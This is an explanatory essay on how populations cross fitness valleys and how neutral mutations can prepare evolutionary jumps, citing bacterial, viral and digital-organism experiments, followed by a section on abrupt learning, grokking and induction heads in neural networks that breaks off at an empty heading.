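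Lineages with neutral mutations tend to survive longer than lineages in a fitness valley, so they have more time to acquire the other mutations needed for a jump. A mutant in a valley competes with fitter relatives, and its descendants usually die out before the next mutation arrives. The width of a valley, meaning the number of mutations needed to cross it, therefore matters much more than its depth. A single mutation can take an organism to the bottom of a deep valley, but its lineage is unlikely to survive there long enough to collect several more. The common analogy with a ball that random jolts push over a hill is misleading here, because the height of the hill matters most for the ball.

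### A jump that needs two mutations

Suppose an asexual population of N = 10,000 needs mutation A and then mutation B. Neither helps without the other. Each occurs with probability μ = 0.00001 per birth, and a new double mutant has a 0.2 chance of spreading rather than dying out by chance while it is rare. If both mutations had to occur in the same birth, a successful double mutant would arise only about once in 5 million generations.

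*The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys* (Weissman, Desai and colleagues, 2009) explains why the usual wait is far shorter. In the first case, A is neutral. The lineage of a new A mutant usually dies out within a few generations. But with a probability of about 1/T it lasts for T generations, and by then it typically has about T members. Over its lifetime, such a lineage provides about T × T births in which B could occur.

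Each of those births produces a successful double mutant with a probability of 0.2 × μ, or 2 in a million. A lineage is therefore likely to succeed once T × T reaches about 500,000, which means T ≈ 707. About one A mutant in 707 founds a lineage that lasts this long. New A mutants arise N × μ = 0.1 times per generation, or once every ten generations, so

wait with neutral A ≈ 1 / (N × μ × √(0.2 × μ)) ≈ 7,000 generations.

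The successful lineage then drifts for another 500 generations or so before B occurs in it.

If A instead lowers fitness by 5%, selection rarely lets its lineage grow beyond about 1/0.05 = 20 members. About one lineage in 20 gets that far, and it provides roughly 20 × 20 = 400 births. The chance that a new A mutant leads to success is then 1/20 × 400 × 0.2 × μ, which equals 0.2 × μ / 0.05, or 4 in 100,000. This gives

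wait with costly A ≈ 1 / (N × μ × 0.2 × μ / 0.05) = 250,000 generations.

In both cases, carriers of A usually remain a minority until one of them acquires B, and the double mutant then spreads. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2004) studied this process in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics*, using a model of cells that accumulate mutations on the way to cancer. Biologists now call it stochastic tunnelling, though *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* applies the term only to the much rarer case in which both mutations arise in one generation.

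The formulas hold under two conditions. The population must be large enough for a lineage to reach the necessary size while remaining a minority, which means well over 707 individuals if A is neutral and more than about 140 if A is harmful. N × μ must also be well below 1, so that successful lineages arise one at a time. Weissman and colleagues checked their theory against simulations, with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed very well except when N × μ was close to 1, where the prediction for a neutral first step was off by about 30%.

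The shorter wait also applies if mutation A is slightly harmful, as long as it reduces fitness by much less than 2 × √(0.2 × μ), or about 0.28% in this example. If it reduces fitness by 0.03%, the wait rises from about 7,000 generations to about 7,900. Yet selection outweighs chance for this mutation by the earlier rule for nearly neutral mutations, because 10,000 × 0.0003 = 3. A very slightly beneficial mutation can also fail that rule and still allow the shorter wait. A strict test of neutrality can therefore exclude mutations that make a later jump more likely in the same way neutral ones do.

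If A and B can occur in either order, the one that does less harm on its own will usually come first. If A alone is neutral and B alone reduces fitness by 5%, the waits calculated above imply that A comes first in about 97% of cases. *Regulatory mechanism predates the evolution of self-organizing capacity in simulated ant-like robots* describes such a bias. Robots that responded to a scent trail but could not regulate the response crowded onto the trail and did worse, whereas the regulating trait alone had no effect. The regulating trait usually evolved first.

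The advantage of neutrality grows with the number of mutations the jump needs. If it needs a third mutation and the intermediate stages are neutral, the wait becomes about 12 times longer, although a population of 10,000 is barely large enough for the formula behind that estimate to apply. If each intermediate stage reduces fitness by 5%, the third mutation makes the wait 5,000 times longer, or more than a billion generations.

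### Smaller and larger populations

In a population of 100, a neutral lineage cannot reach 707 members, so mutation A usually has to spread through the whole population by chance before B occurs. New A mutants arise 100 × μ times per generation, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. The population size therefore cancels out, and this stage takes 1/μ = 100,000 generations on average. Once the whole population carries A, a successful double mutant arises after about 5,000 more generations. If A reduces fitness by 5%, its chance of taking over falls to about 1 in 2,900, and the total wait rises to about 2.9 million generations.

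| Population size | Wait if A is neutral | Wait if A costs 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 105,000 generations | 2.9 million generations | 27 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 generations | 250,000 generations | 35 |
| 10 million | 90 generations | 250 generations | 3 |

The last row uses the formulas that Weissman and colleagues give for populations in which N × μ is well above 1. With 10 million individuals, 100 new A mutants appear in every generation. Even if A reduces fitness by 5%, about 2,000 individuals carry it at any time, and B soon occurs in one of them. Whether the first step is neutral then makes little difference, because the population no longer depends on one unusually lucky lineage.

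Dividing a population into small groups can also shorten the wait. *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* (Bitbol and Schwab, 2014) finds that this helps significantly only if the groups are so small that A has to take over a group before B arrives. If we split the 10,000 individuals into 100 groups of 100, the first group should cross after about 3,200 generations, a little over twice as fast as the undivided population. Migrants would still have to carry the double mutant to the other groups.

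All these calculations assume that organisms do not exchange genes. Exchange can bring A and B together from different individuals, but can also separate them again. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher calculate in *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations* that a low rate of exchange speeds up the crossing, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, and that a high rate slows it. The effect reverses when the rate is about equal to the advantage of the double mutant.

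### How neutral change can delay a jump

Neutral mutations have no tendency to lead towards an exit. For example, suppose all 1,024 strings of ten bits are equally fit and one of them is the exit. If a string is two mutations away from the exit, only two of its ten single mutations bring it closer, and the other eight take it further away. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield calculated that a single lineage with a mutation rate of 0.005 per bit needs about 23,000 generations to find the exit, almost regardless of how close it starts, because it usually drifts away before reaching it.

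A population finds the exit faster than a single lineage. In simulations, 250 strings found it after about 25 generations when they all started two mutations away, and after about 227 when they started four away. But members of a population are related, so many explore the same genotypes, and doubling the population therefore shortened the search by a factor of only about 1.7. Doubling the mutation rate shortened it by a factor of about 2.5, because it made the strings move faster and also spread them out.

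A higher mutation rate can also make a population lose what it has already gained. In simulations with the same settings, a genotype needed an advantage of about 6% to keep a stable share of the population. With a smaller advantage, chance and mutation soon removed every copy, and the population drifted as it would have without the better genotype.

Neutrality also reduces the number of mutations that have any effect. Biologists call an organism robust if most mutations leave its traits unchanged. Suppose an improvement is one mutation away from every genotype on a neutral network. Moving along the network then brings the improvement no closer. If the neutral share of mutations rises from 50% to 90%, the supply of mutations with an effect falls to a fifth, and the wait for the improvement becomes five times as long.

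When only a few genotypes on the network have access to the improvement, some robustness helps. A population needs neutral mutations to explore the network and other mutations to leave it. The two-mutation formula roughly estimates the best balance. If q is the neutral share of mutations, and the supply of A is proportional to q and the supply of B to 1 − q, then the speed of the jump is proportional to q × √(1 − q). This is highest when two thirds of mutations are neutral, and falls to about a quarter of the maximum when 99% are. Real genomes will not follow this formula exactly, but it shows why robustness can either help or hinder innovation.

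Drift may also lead a population to an improvement that cuts it off from better ones. In another example from Crutchfield and van Nimwegen, a string gains fitness if its first five bits are all ones or all zeros. The route through ones offers three improvements in total, and the route through zeros offers four. The population finds one or the other first by chance. Once it has settled on ones, it can reach zeros only by mutating all five bits, and the intermediate strings are less fit, so it will probably never switch.

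A small immediate improvement can keep a population from reaching a larger, more distant one. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) models a population that can either take a directly useful mutation or cross a fitness plateau or valley to something better. In the model, populations of intermediate size are the most likely to take the immediate gain, while smaller and larger ones more often reach the distant improvement.

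### How neutral preparation would look in frozen samples

How long a plateau has lasted is usually a poor guide to how soon it will end. In the population of 10,000, the chance of a successful A mutant arising is the same in every generation, so the wait for one follows an exponential distribution. After 7,000 generations without success, the expected remaining wait is still about 7,000. About one population in seven would wait more than 14,000 generations.

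A replay experiment would show little potentiation in such a population. Carriers of neutral A are usually a small minority, and most of their lineages die out, so a strain picked at random from a late sample would probably be no more likely than the ancestor to make the jump. In the population of 100, by contrast, every individual carries A once it has taken over, and the expected remaining wait falls from 105,000 generations to 5,000, although fitness has not changed.

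A particular neutral mutation takes over a population by drift once every 1/μ generations on average, where μ is the rate at which that mutation occurs, whatever the population size. Sharing a genome with a useful mutation does not improve its average chances, because a neutral mutation is no more likely to arise in a cell whose descendants win than in any other cell. This makes it harder to explain Blount's replays by neutral mutations, because the greater success of late strains suggests that at least one preparing mutation had become common in part of the population.

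For Lenski's bacteria, μ for a single DNA letter is very roughly one in a billion, based on the figures in the previous section. The chance that a particular neutral letter change would take over within 20,000 generations is therefore about 1 in 50,000. Neutral preparation would be likely only if tens of thousands of different changes could each have made the later jump more likely. By contrast, a single useful mutation can spread within a few hundred generations.

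## Have experiments shown that neutral variation speeds up innovation?

Experiments have shown that neutral variation can speed up innovation, but in the clearest ones, which used RNA and proteins, researchers changed the conditions after the variation had built up. The evidence from unchanged conditions is thinner and more mixed. A virus gained a new way into its host through mutations that were useful before the new ability existed. Digital organisms, which are self-copying computer programs, never evolved their most complex function when only that function was rewarded. When researchers replayed the evolution of such organisms, they found neutral mutations that greatly raised the chance of a later ability, but they also found useful and harmful mutations that did the same.

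### Hidden variation in molecules

Genomes can differ in ways that have no effect now but gain one after another mutation or a change of environment. Biologists call these differences hidden, or cryptic, genetic variation, and a population accumulates them as it spreads along a neutral network. To test whether they speed up innovation, researchers let one population accumulate them, keep another uniform, and then select both for the same new task.

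Eric Hayden, Evandro Ferrada and Andreas Wagner tested whether neutral variation speeds up adaptation in an RNA enzyme in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (2011). They repeatedly mutated the enzyme and kept the molecules that still acted on their usual target, so the sequences drifted apart while the activity remained. They then selected for activity on a chemically altered target. Populations with this variation adapted faster than one without it, because some of their sequences already happened to suit the new target.

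Jia Zheng, Joshua Payne and Wagner tested this with a yellow fluorescent protein in *Cryptic genetic variation accelerates evolution by opening access to diverse adaptive peaks* (2019). They first selected variants that stayed yellow, then selected for green. The populations with hidden variation reached higher fitness and a greater variety of successful genotypes. Some of the accumulated mutations were slightly harmful rather than neutral, but they helped because they relaxed the order in which the useful mutations had to arise.

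Both experiments show that earlier neutral change can speed up a later adaptation. Neither reproduces a late jump in a fixed environment, because the researchers changed the selection pressure between the two phases. Green fluorescence brought no benefit during the first phase, whereas citrate was in Lenski's flasks from the first day. A closer experiment would reward the new activity from the start and compare populations that can and cannot drift.

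Permissive mutations have little visible effect themselves but allow an organism to tolerate a later mutation that would otherwise harm it. Jesse Bloom, Lizhi Ian Gong and David Baltimore traced a case in *Permissive secondary mutations enable the evolution of influenza oseltamivir resistance* (2010). A mutation called H274Y makes influenza resistant to the drug oseltamivir but reduces the amount of an important viral protein that reaches the surface of infected cells. Biologists had long thought that H274Y made the virus too weak to spread. Yet from the 2007–2008 season, resistant viruses quickly became predominant among seasonal H1N1 strains. Two mutations that offset the loss of surface protein had arisen shortly before.

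This clearly shows epistasis, but it does not show that the earlier mutations were neutral. They may have spread because they helped the virus in some other way, and the immunity of its human hosts was constantly changing. Permissive mutations can also be very rare. In *Historical contingency and its biophysical basis in glucocorticoid receptor evolution* (2014), Michael Harms and Joseph Thornton searched thousands of variants of a reconstructed ancient hormone receptor. They recovered historical permissive mutations but found no alternatives. If that is typical, few of the mutations that spread by drift will be permissive.

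### A virus with a second way in

Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. Justin Meyer and colleagues grew phage and bacteria together in 96 cultures for 20 days, with the same hundredfold daily dilution that Lenski uses. In 24 of the cultures, the phage evolved to enter through another surface protein, OmpF, after 12 days on average. This takes four mutations in one phage gene. Phages with only three of them could not use OmpF at all, so the ability appears only with the fourth.

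Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016) investigated how the phage collected four mutations so quickly in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus*. They took one phage from each of six populations, dating from four days before the new ability appeared, and competed it against the ancestor. All six were fitter than the ancestor on bacteria that had evolved partial resistance, and four were also clearly fitter on the original bacteria. The intermediate phages attached faster to LamB, the receptor they already used to enter bacteria, so selection favoured them for improving an existing ability.

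The bacteria's evolution often strengthened this selection. By day 8, mutants that make less LamB had nearly taken over every culture, which favoured phages that were good at finding the remaining LamB. Four of the six phages had a larger advantage on these resistant bacteria than on the original ones, one had a smaller advantage, and one did about equally well on both. The host therefore changed between the first and second weeks, even though the experimenters kept the same rules throughout.

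Burmeister and colleagues tested whole phages, each with several mutations, so a few of these may still have been neutral. But together, the preparatory mutations were useful when they spread. A quarter of the populations succeeded within 20 days, which would be hard to explain if the phages had needed to drift through three neutral stages.

### More mutations, or more varied selection

Karve and Wagner (2022), in *Environmental complexity is more important than mutation*, asked what gives bacteria abilities they do not yet need. They evolved a normal strain and one that mutates 22 times as fast in rising doses of one, three or five antibiotics. They then moved the evolved bacteria into 52 toxic environments where neither ancestor could grow, and counted how many the bacteria could now survive in.

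With one antibiotic, the fast mutators accumulated three to twelve times as many mutations as the normal strain but did not gain more of these latent abilities. With more antibiotics, both strains gained more abilities. The populations facing several antibiotics also evolved for longer, about 600 generations instead of 100 to 200, but the pattern held when Karve and Wagner controlled for time. Several antibiotics at once seem to favour mutations with broad effects, such as changes to pumps that expel many poisons from the cell.

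These abilities were by-products of selection for something else. The fast mutators' extra mutations were probably mostly neutral, and they brought no measurable gain. But the test counted only abilities the bacteria already had. Neutral mutations are supposed to help by leaving bacteria one mutation away from a new ability, and the test would have missed that. The environment was also not fixed, since the antibiotic doses rose during evolution and the tests took place under new conditions.

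*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes a simpler experiment. Shira Zion, Sophia Katz and Ruth Hershberg put five populations of bacteria into fresh medium in July 2015 and never fed them again. The survivors live on the remains of dead cells. Over the first six years, the researchers sequenced 637 strains and looked for pairs of mutations that occur together unusually often.

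The researchers found 268 genes or other stretches of DNA that had mutated independently in at least two lineages or populations. Of these, 91 belonged to at least one such pair, and in most of the reliable pairs the same member always mutated first. They also know what one pair does. *E. coli* releases butyrate during its first day in fresh medium but normally cannot feed on it. Mutations in the genes *atoC* or *atoS* appeared only in cells that already had a mutation in *fadR*, and the combination lets the cells grow on butyrate.

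This suggests that one mutation often prepares the way for another, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not restart evolution with and without the first mutation. Some pairs of mutations may occur in a particular order because food sources in the flask change in similar ways each time. The method also largely excludes neutral mutations, because it considers only places that mutated repeatedly in separate lineages, and such repetition is a sign of selection. It would miss a neutral mutation that happened once and mattered later.

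### When simpler functions earn nothing

Digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. The software records every birth, so researchers can follow a lineage without gaps. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used the Avida platform to study the evolution of EQU, a logic function that compares two strings of 32 bits and marks where they agree. The ancestor could copy itself but not perform any logic. Organisms that performed one of the simplest functions received twice as much energy to run their code, and the reward rose with difficulty to 32 times as much for EQU.

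Under these fixed rules, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. In 19 of them, the first organism that could perform it differed from its parent by a single mutation. But that mutation worked only because of many earlier ones. In the most closely studied lineage, the first organism with EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 destroyed the function. Twenty-seven of those 35 had arisen during the experiment.

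The researchers then ran 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded. None evolved it, although they produced an average of 21.5 million genotypes, compared with 12.2 million in the first set. Removing the reward for only one or two simpler functions made little difference, and 124 of 360 such populations still evolved EQU. The populations seem to have needed some simpler functions that were rewarded when they arose, but no particular one was necessary.

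None of the 50 EQU-only populations evolved EQU, which is the most direct evidence against neutral change as a sufficient cause. Mutations could still produce the simpler functions in these populations, but selection did not preserve them. Zero successes in 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, so drift alone may occasionally be enough, but it was far less effective than drift combined with selection for simpler functions.

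The closely studied lineage reached EQU after 111 steps, of which 45 were useful, 48 neutral and 18 harmful. A step is a birth at which the offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The count does not show how many of the neutral steps helped the lineage reach EQU, because a lineage collects neutral mutations whether or not they help.

EQU depended on one of the harmful mutations. The mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU. When Lenski and colleagues reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism with EQU, the function disappeared. Across the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU appeared was harmful in five, and EQU depended on that harmful mutation in three.

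### Replaying a lineage step by step

Blount's replays with frozen bacteria could only compare samples hundreds of generations apart. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), in *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, restarted evolution in Avida from successive members of a single lineage. Their organisms follow a path by reading a number at each point and choosing the matching move. The numbers for "left" and "right" are set at random at each organism's birth, so to perform perfectly it must learn during its life which is which, a simple form of associative learning.

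Only 16 of 200 populations evolved and kept the ability to learn. Ferguson and Ofria chose four successful lineages and restarted evolution about 50 times from every fiftieth step. They then did the same from every step in the stretches where the success rate rose most. In each lineage, they found one step that raised the chance of evolving learning by 36 to 64 percentage points.

| Lineage | Effect of the step on fitness at the time | Chance of evolving learning | Further steps before learning appeared |
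|---|---|---|---|
| A | Neutral | Rose to 92% | 53 |
| B | Useful | Rose from 44% to 80% | 91 |
| C | Harmful | Rose by 64 points | 26 |
| D | Neutral | Rose by 50 points | 8 |

The step in lineage A made an important instruction redundant. Nothing changed at first, but a later mutation could now replace that instruction with a right turn without breaking the program. In lineage D, the step added a comparison that had no effect until another mutation used it. The step increased the number of possible two-mutation changes that would produce learning from fewer than 800 to more than 100,000.

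These are clear examples of neutral preparation under unchanged rules, but four cases are too few to estimate how common it is. Two out of four is also close to the 43% of steps that were neutral on the way to EQU, so these cases are not evidence that neutral mutations prepare a jump better than other mutations do. Ferguson and Ofria also chose mostly the shortest successful lineages, which may not be typical.

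Lineage A shows that drift can also undo preparation. An earlier neutral mutation, at step 432, had raised the chance of learning above 50%, but by step 480 the chance had fallen to 20%. The program had contained code that stored the number for a left turn, but the code was not yet in use. Since it brought no benefit, selection did not protect it, and later mutations broke it. The lineage had to evolve a replacement before it could learn.

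Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, repeated the work on a larger scale and with a harder task. Learning evolved in 50 of 4,000 populations, and he replayed all 50 lineages. Most steps he tested hardly changed the chance of success, and the median change was zero. But the largest single step in each lineage raised it by an average of 42 percentage points (range 20 to 88). In 30 lineages, that step was a single mutation.

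Some of the smaller rises may be noise. Each estimate comes from 50 replays, and Ferguson picked the largest rise from a window that was usually 50 steps long. If the true chance stayed at 50% throughout the window, the largest apparent rise between neighbouring steps would typically be about 20 points. Noise cannot explain the average rise of 42 points, let alone a rise of 88.

Single mutations can have large effects in living organisms as well as in software. Ferguson cites an experiment on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, in which either of two mutations raised the chance of evolving resistance to a set concentration of the antibiotic colistin from under 5% to over 70%. The largest rise he finds in Blount's data is about 13 percentage points, between samples 500 generations apart.

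He also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. In seven of them, the chance of evolving it never rose above 6%, but in one it reached 46% before falling again. A population can therefore have a substantial chance of gaining an ability during a plateau and still not gain it.

### One mutant is not a population

The replays probably exaggerate how suddenly a population's prospects improved. In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson tested this in a simpler simulation, where they could restart exact copies of entire populations. They compared these restarts with others that began from a single genotype. Restarts from a genotype in the lineage that would eventually win, as in the Avida replays, overestimated the chance of success on average, while restarts from the most common genotype at the time underestimated it.

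The difference arises because a new mutation begins in one organism. Every organism in a replay of lineage A at step 484 descends from a carrier of the redundant instruction. In the original population, up to 3,599 other organisms lacked it, and a lineage with a neutral mutation usually dies out within a few generations. The mutation greatly improved the prospects of its carrier's descendants if they survived, but barely changed the population's prospects when it arose. Escondo and Ferguson think Blount's replays have the opposite bias, because a single bacterial strain picked from a sample is most likely to be a common type.

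### Large worlds without a reward

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard (2025) studied a different condition for innovation, the size of the world. In *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, they simulated agents that look for food and water on a grid of up to about a million squares. Each agent has a small neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights, which stay fixed during its life. Its offspring inherit the weights with small random changes. There is no reward or training target, so a behaviour spreads only if it helps agents survive and reproduce.

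The largest populations exceeded 60,000 agents. Where water and food lay far apart, agents with a sense of direction evolved to make long trips inland and back, though less reliably in small worlds. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports that useful behaviours in small worlds sometimes appeared and then vanished, either because of early accidents or because mutations spread that were harmful in the long run.

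A large, stable world may therefore help partly by preventing a new ability from being lost. Blount's citrate users also nearly died out after they first arose. But the comparison of world sizes does not isolate the effect of neutral change, because Bejjani and colleagues increased the starting population along with the area, and a larger population produces more mutations of every kind.

### Neutral change when nothing else changes

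When the rules stay fixed, neutral mutations can prepare a jump, but these experiments do not show that such mutations are the usual cause or that a longer plateau makes a jump more likely. The best examples also come from organisms with extremely high mutation rates. In the EQU experiment, an instruction changed into one particular other instruction about once in 10,000 copies. By the rule in the previous section, a given neutral change of this kind takes over a population about once every 10,000 generations, and each run lasted nearly 16,000 generations at the ancestor's speed. A given neutral change to a single DNA letter in Lenski's bacteria would take over about once in billions of generations.

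Drift therefore has far more opportunity in Avida than in a flask of bacteria, so the neutral steps in lineages A and D are weak evidence of how often the same thing happens in nature. The high mutation rate also makes the failure of the EQU-only populations more significant. Drift was fast enough to replace much of the genome during a run, yet none of the 50 populations evolved the function without rewards along the way.

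A more direct test would let the same digital organisms evolve under two conditions, one normal and one in which the software reverses every neutral mutation as it arises. According to Ferguson, Covert and colleagues did this with harmful mutations and found that allowing them can make complex functions more likely to evolve. None of the experiments described here did this with neutral mutations. Replays can identify individual neutral mutations that helped, but drift also destroys useful preparation, as it did in lineage A. Only a comparison of evolution with and without neutral mutations would show which effect is larger.

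## Do neural networks gain abilities abruptly when data and objective stay the same?

Neural networks, like digital organisms, can gain abilities abruptly while the rules stay the same. Several of these jumps also appear on graded measures, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. But the best-documented jumps in language models came early in training, and the clearest late improvements occurred in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Evidence for grokking in large language model training is weak.

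In grokking, a network learns its training examples first and only much later begins to answer unseen examples correctly. Abrupt learning differs in that the training loss itself stays level and then drops, so during the plateau the network can't yet answer the training examples correctly either.

### Grokking on arithmetic tables

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on part of a table of calculations and tested whether they could fill in the rest. One table contained division modulo 97, in which 3 divided by 2 is 50, because 2 × 50 = 100, which is 3 more than 97. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about its size. It trained on half of the table's 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries.

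The network answered nearly all the training examples correctly in under 1,000 steps. On the other half of the table, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. By then, at the usual 512 examples per step, it had gone through each training example about 110,000 times.

This improvement came very late, but whether it looks abrupt depends on the scale of the graph. On a logarithmic axis, the stretch from 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps is as wide as the stretch from 100 to 1,000, so the rise looks steep even though it may have taken up most of the training steps.

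Power and colleagues chose the settings of this run to show how late the improvement can come. They left out weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, although it greatly reduces the amount of data a network needs. The delay also depends on the share of the table used for training. For a table that combines rearrangements of five objects, when that share was around 25% to 30%, removing one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples by 40% to 50%. Removing five points would therefore multiply that time by five to eight. Learning the training examples still took only 1,000 to 10,000 steps. With much larger shares, networks improved on training and unseen examples at nearly the same time.

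Some plateaus lasted until training stopped. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorised their examples, even when trained on 95% of the table for 100,000 steps. A longer run might have succeeded, but it is impossible to tell from the flat curve.

Grokking can occur outside arithmetic, and arithmetic tasks do not always produce it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, text and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic tasks. A preliminary check in *Too Big to Think* (2025) found no grokking on addition and subtraction. Despite prolonged training, accuracy stayed at 0% on one held-out group of problems and levelled off near 98% on familiar kinds of problem.

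### Claims of grokking in large language models

Large language models usually go through their training text only about once, so most of their training doesn't repeat examples they have already learned. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless claim to have found grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They compared ten checkpoints and counted a training passage as memorised once the loss on it became low and stable. They briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it on benchmark questions.

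They found no grokking across the training data as a whole, so they looked for it in smaller groups. They grouped training passages by when the model memorised them and test questions by when it began to get them consistently right, then paired training groups with test groups of similar content. In the four mathematics pairs they show, the test score jumps some time after the loss on the training passages has levelled off.

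This way of sorting the questions guarantees that each group's score jumps from 0% to 100%, even if the model's overall ability improves smoothly, because a group contains only questions that the model got wrong at one checkpoint and right at every later one. The sorting does not guarantee the delay, but the delay depends on which groups Li and colleagues paired, and they can time it only to about a tenth of the run because they used ten checkpoints. Their results would look much the same if the model improved steadily and learned to answer harder questions later.

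### Sudden falls in the training loss

Baherwani and colleagues produced abrupt learning with an artificial task. A network reads 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The choice of the three stays the same throughout training, but the network has to discover it. Knowing only two of the three bits doesn't help, because the third determines whether the count is odd or even.

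The total loss fell in sharp drops separated by long plateaus. Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit and found that a drop occurred when the network learned the rule for one more bit. One drop occurred between steps 2,500 and 3,000. Networks with different seeds learned the bits in different orders and at different times.

The network was a transformer, the type used in most current language models. Transformers contain many attention heads, components that determine how much information each position in the input receives from each earlier position. Shortly before the loss dropped between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads changed from spreading their attention over all the input bits to concentrating it on the relevant ones. When Baherwani and colleagues biased all the heads towards the relevant bits from the start, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

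With the same number of training steps, the network could make no progress at all on a slightly harder version of the task. Given 8 input bits, it learned rules that used any number of them. Given 16, it had most trouble with rules that used about half. Given 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps except rules that used a single bit or all of them. The number of ways to choose the bits grows in a similar way, from 560 for three bits out of 16 to about 600 million for 16 out of 32. In a second task, the relevant positions were always close together, but networks still made no progress in 10,000 steps if the sequence was long enough. When the network was also biased towards nearby positions, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, so stopping a run during the plateau would have made a learnable task look impossible.

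### Early jumps in language models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) described the best-known jump in language models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied 34 transformers during training and focused on attention heads that they call induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely. For example, if a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. Induction heads depend on another head in an earlier layer, which gives each position information about the token before it.

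Olsson and colleagues measured how well a model uses earlier text by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. The difference was less than 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed. A difference of 0.15 means the model gives the right token about 1.16 times as much probability at the later position, while 0.4 means about 1.5 times. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the overall loss curve had a visible bump. No scheduled change in the training settings coincided with the bump.

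Olsson and colleagues also tested whether induction heads caused the improvement. Ordinary one-layer transformers can't form them and showed little improvement. When a small design change made induction heads possible in one layer, these models improved too, and models with more layers improved earlier. Removing the induction heads from small models with only attention layers eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text. The evidence for large models is less convincing, because it was mainly that induction heads formed at the same time as the improvement, and there were only 15 measurements during training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) also found this timing in transformers that learned to label items from examples in the prompt. Their loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

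In large models, this change was abrupt but came early, only 1% to 2% of the way through training. It made some predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appeared after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley", models predicted "Potter" less well than they had before the change.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) reports a similarly early jump in BERT, a language model that learns by guessing words hidden from a text. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, in runs tracked to step 300,000. First, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

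To test whether the change in attention was necessary for the jump in grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues penalised attention to grammatically related words. With this penalty, the model never made the jump. The change in attention therefore prepared the model for the later ability, but it was also useful immediately, since the loss dropped as soon as it happened. Similarly, in the phages that evolved to enter through OmpF, the preparatory mutations had already improved attachment to LamB.

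An early improvement can also compete with other useful solutions. When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps, the model later did better than one trained normally, though the difference was not significant after longer training.

### The same ability at different times

Baherwani and colleagues used the many Pythia checkpoints to find out when particular abilities appear, testing four tasks with one prompt each. The models had to copy a string, complete a word that had appeared earlier, continue a numbered list, and infer that Mary, not John, was receiving something. They counted an ability as present once the correct token was the model's most likely continuation.

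Larger models learned to copy a string, the repetition task mentioned above, sooner and more reliably. The other three abilities also appeared earlier, on average, in larger models. It is unknown whether the small models that never learned to copy would have done so with more training steps. The task with John and Mary was harder, and at around 124 million weights, models trained from most seeds often failed at it.

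The researchers then tested what had changed when an ability appeared. They ran the same prompt through the first checkpoint that had the ability and the one just before it, then copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one without changing the earlier checkpoint's weights. Copying the patterns of the 16 attention heads with the largest individual effects gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability.

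This suggests that the earlier model could already use the relevant information but did not attend to the right tokens. The test gave the earlier model a lot of help, though. In a copying task, an attention pattern that points to the right token supplies much of the answer, and Baherwani and colleagues had selected the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt. The result is still strong evidence that much of what the ability needed was in place before the jump.

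On the artificial tasks, transformers with more attention heads learned better. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern. If so, larger models would gain abilities earlier for much the same reason that larger populations produce rare mutations sooner. But on the task with 16 input bits, adding layers either did not help or made learning much worse.

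In another experiment, models were trained on artificial sequences before ordinary text. They then learned to complete a repeated word earlier in the ordinary-text training, but did not consistently learn to continue a numbered list earlier. The experiment used only four seeds, which is few when timing varies so much between runs.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

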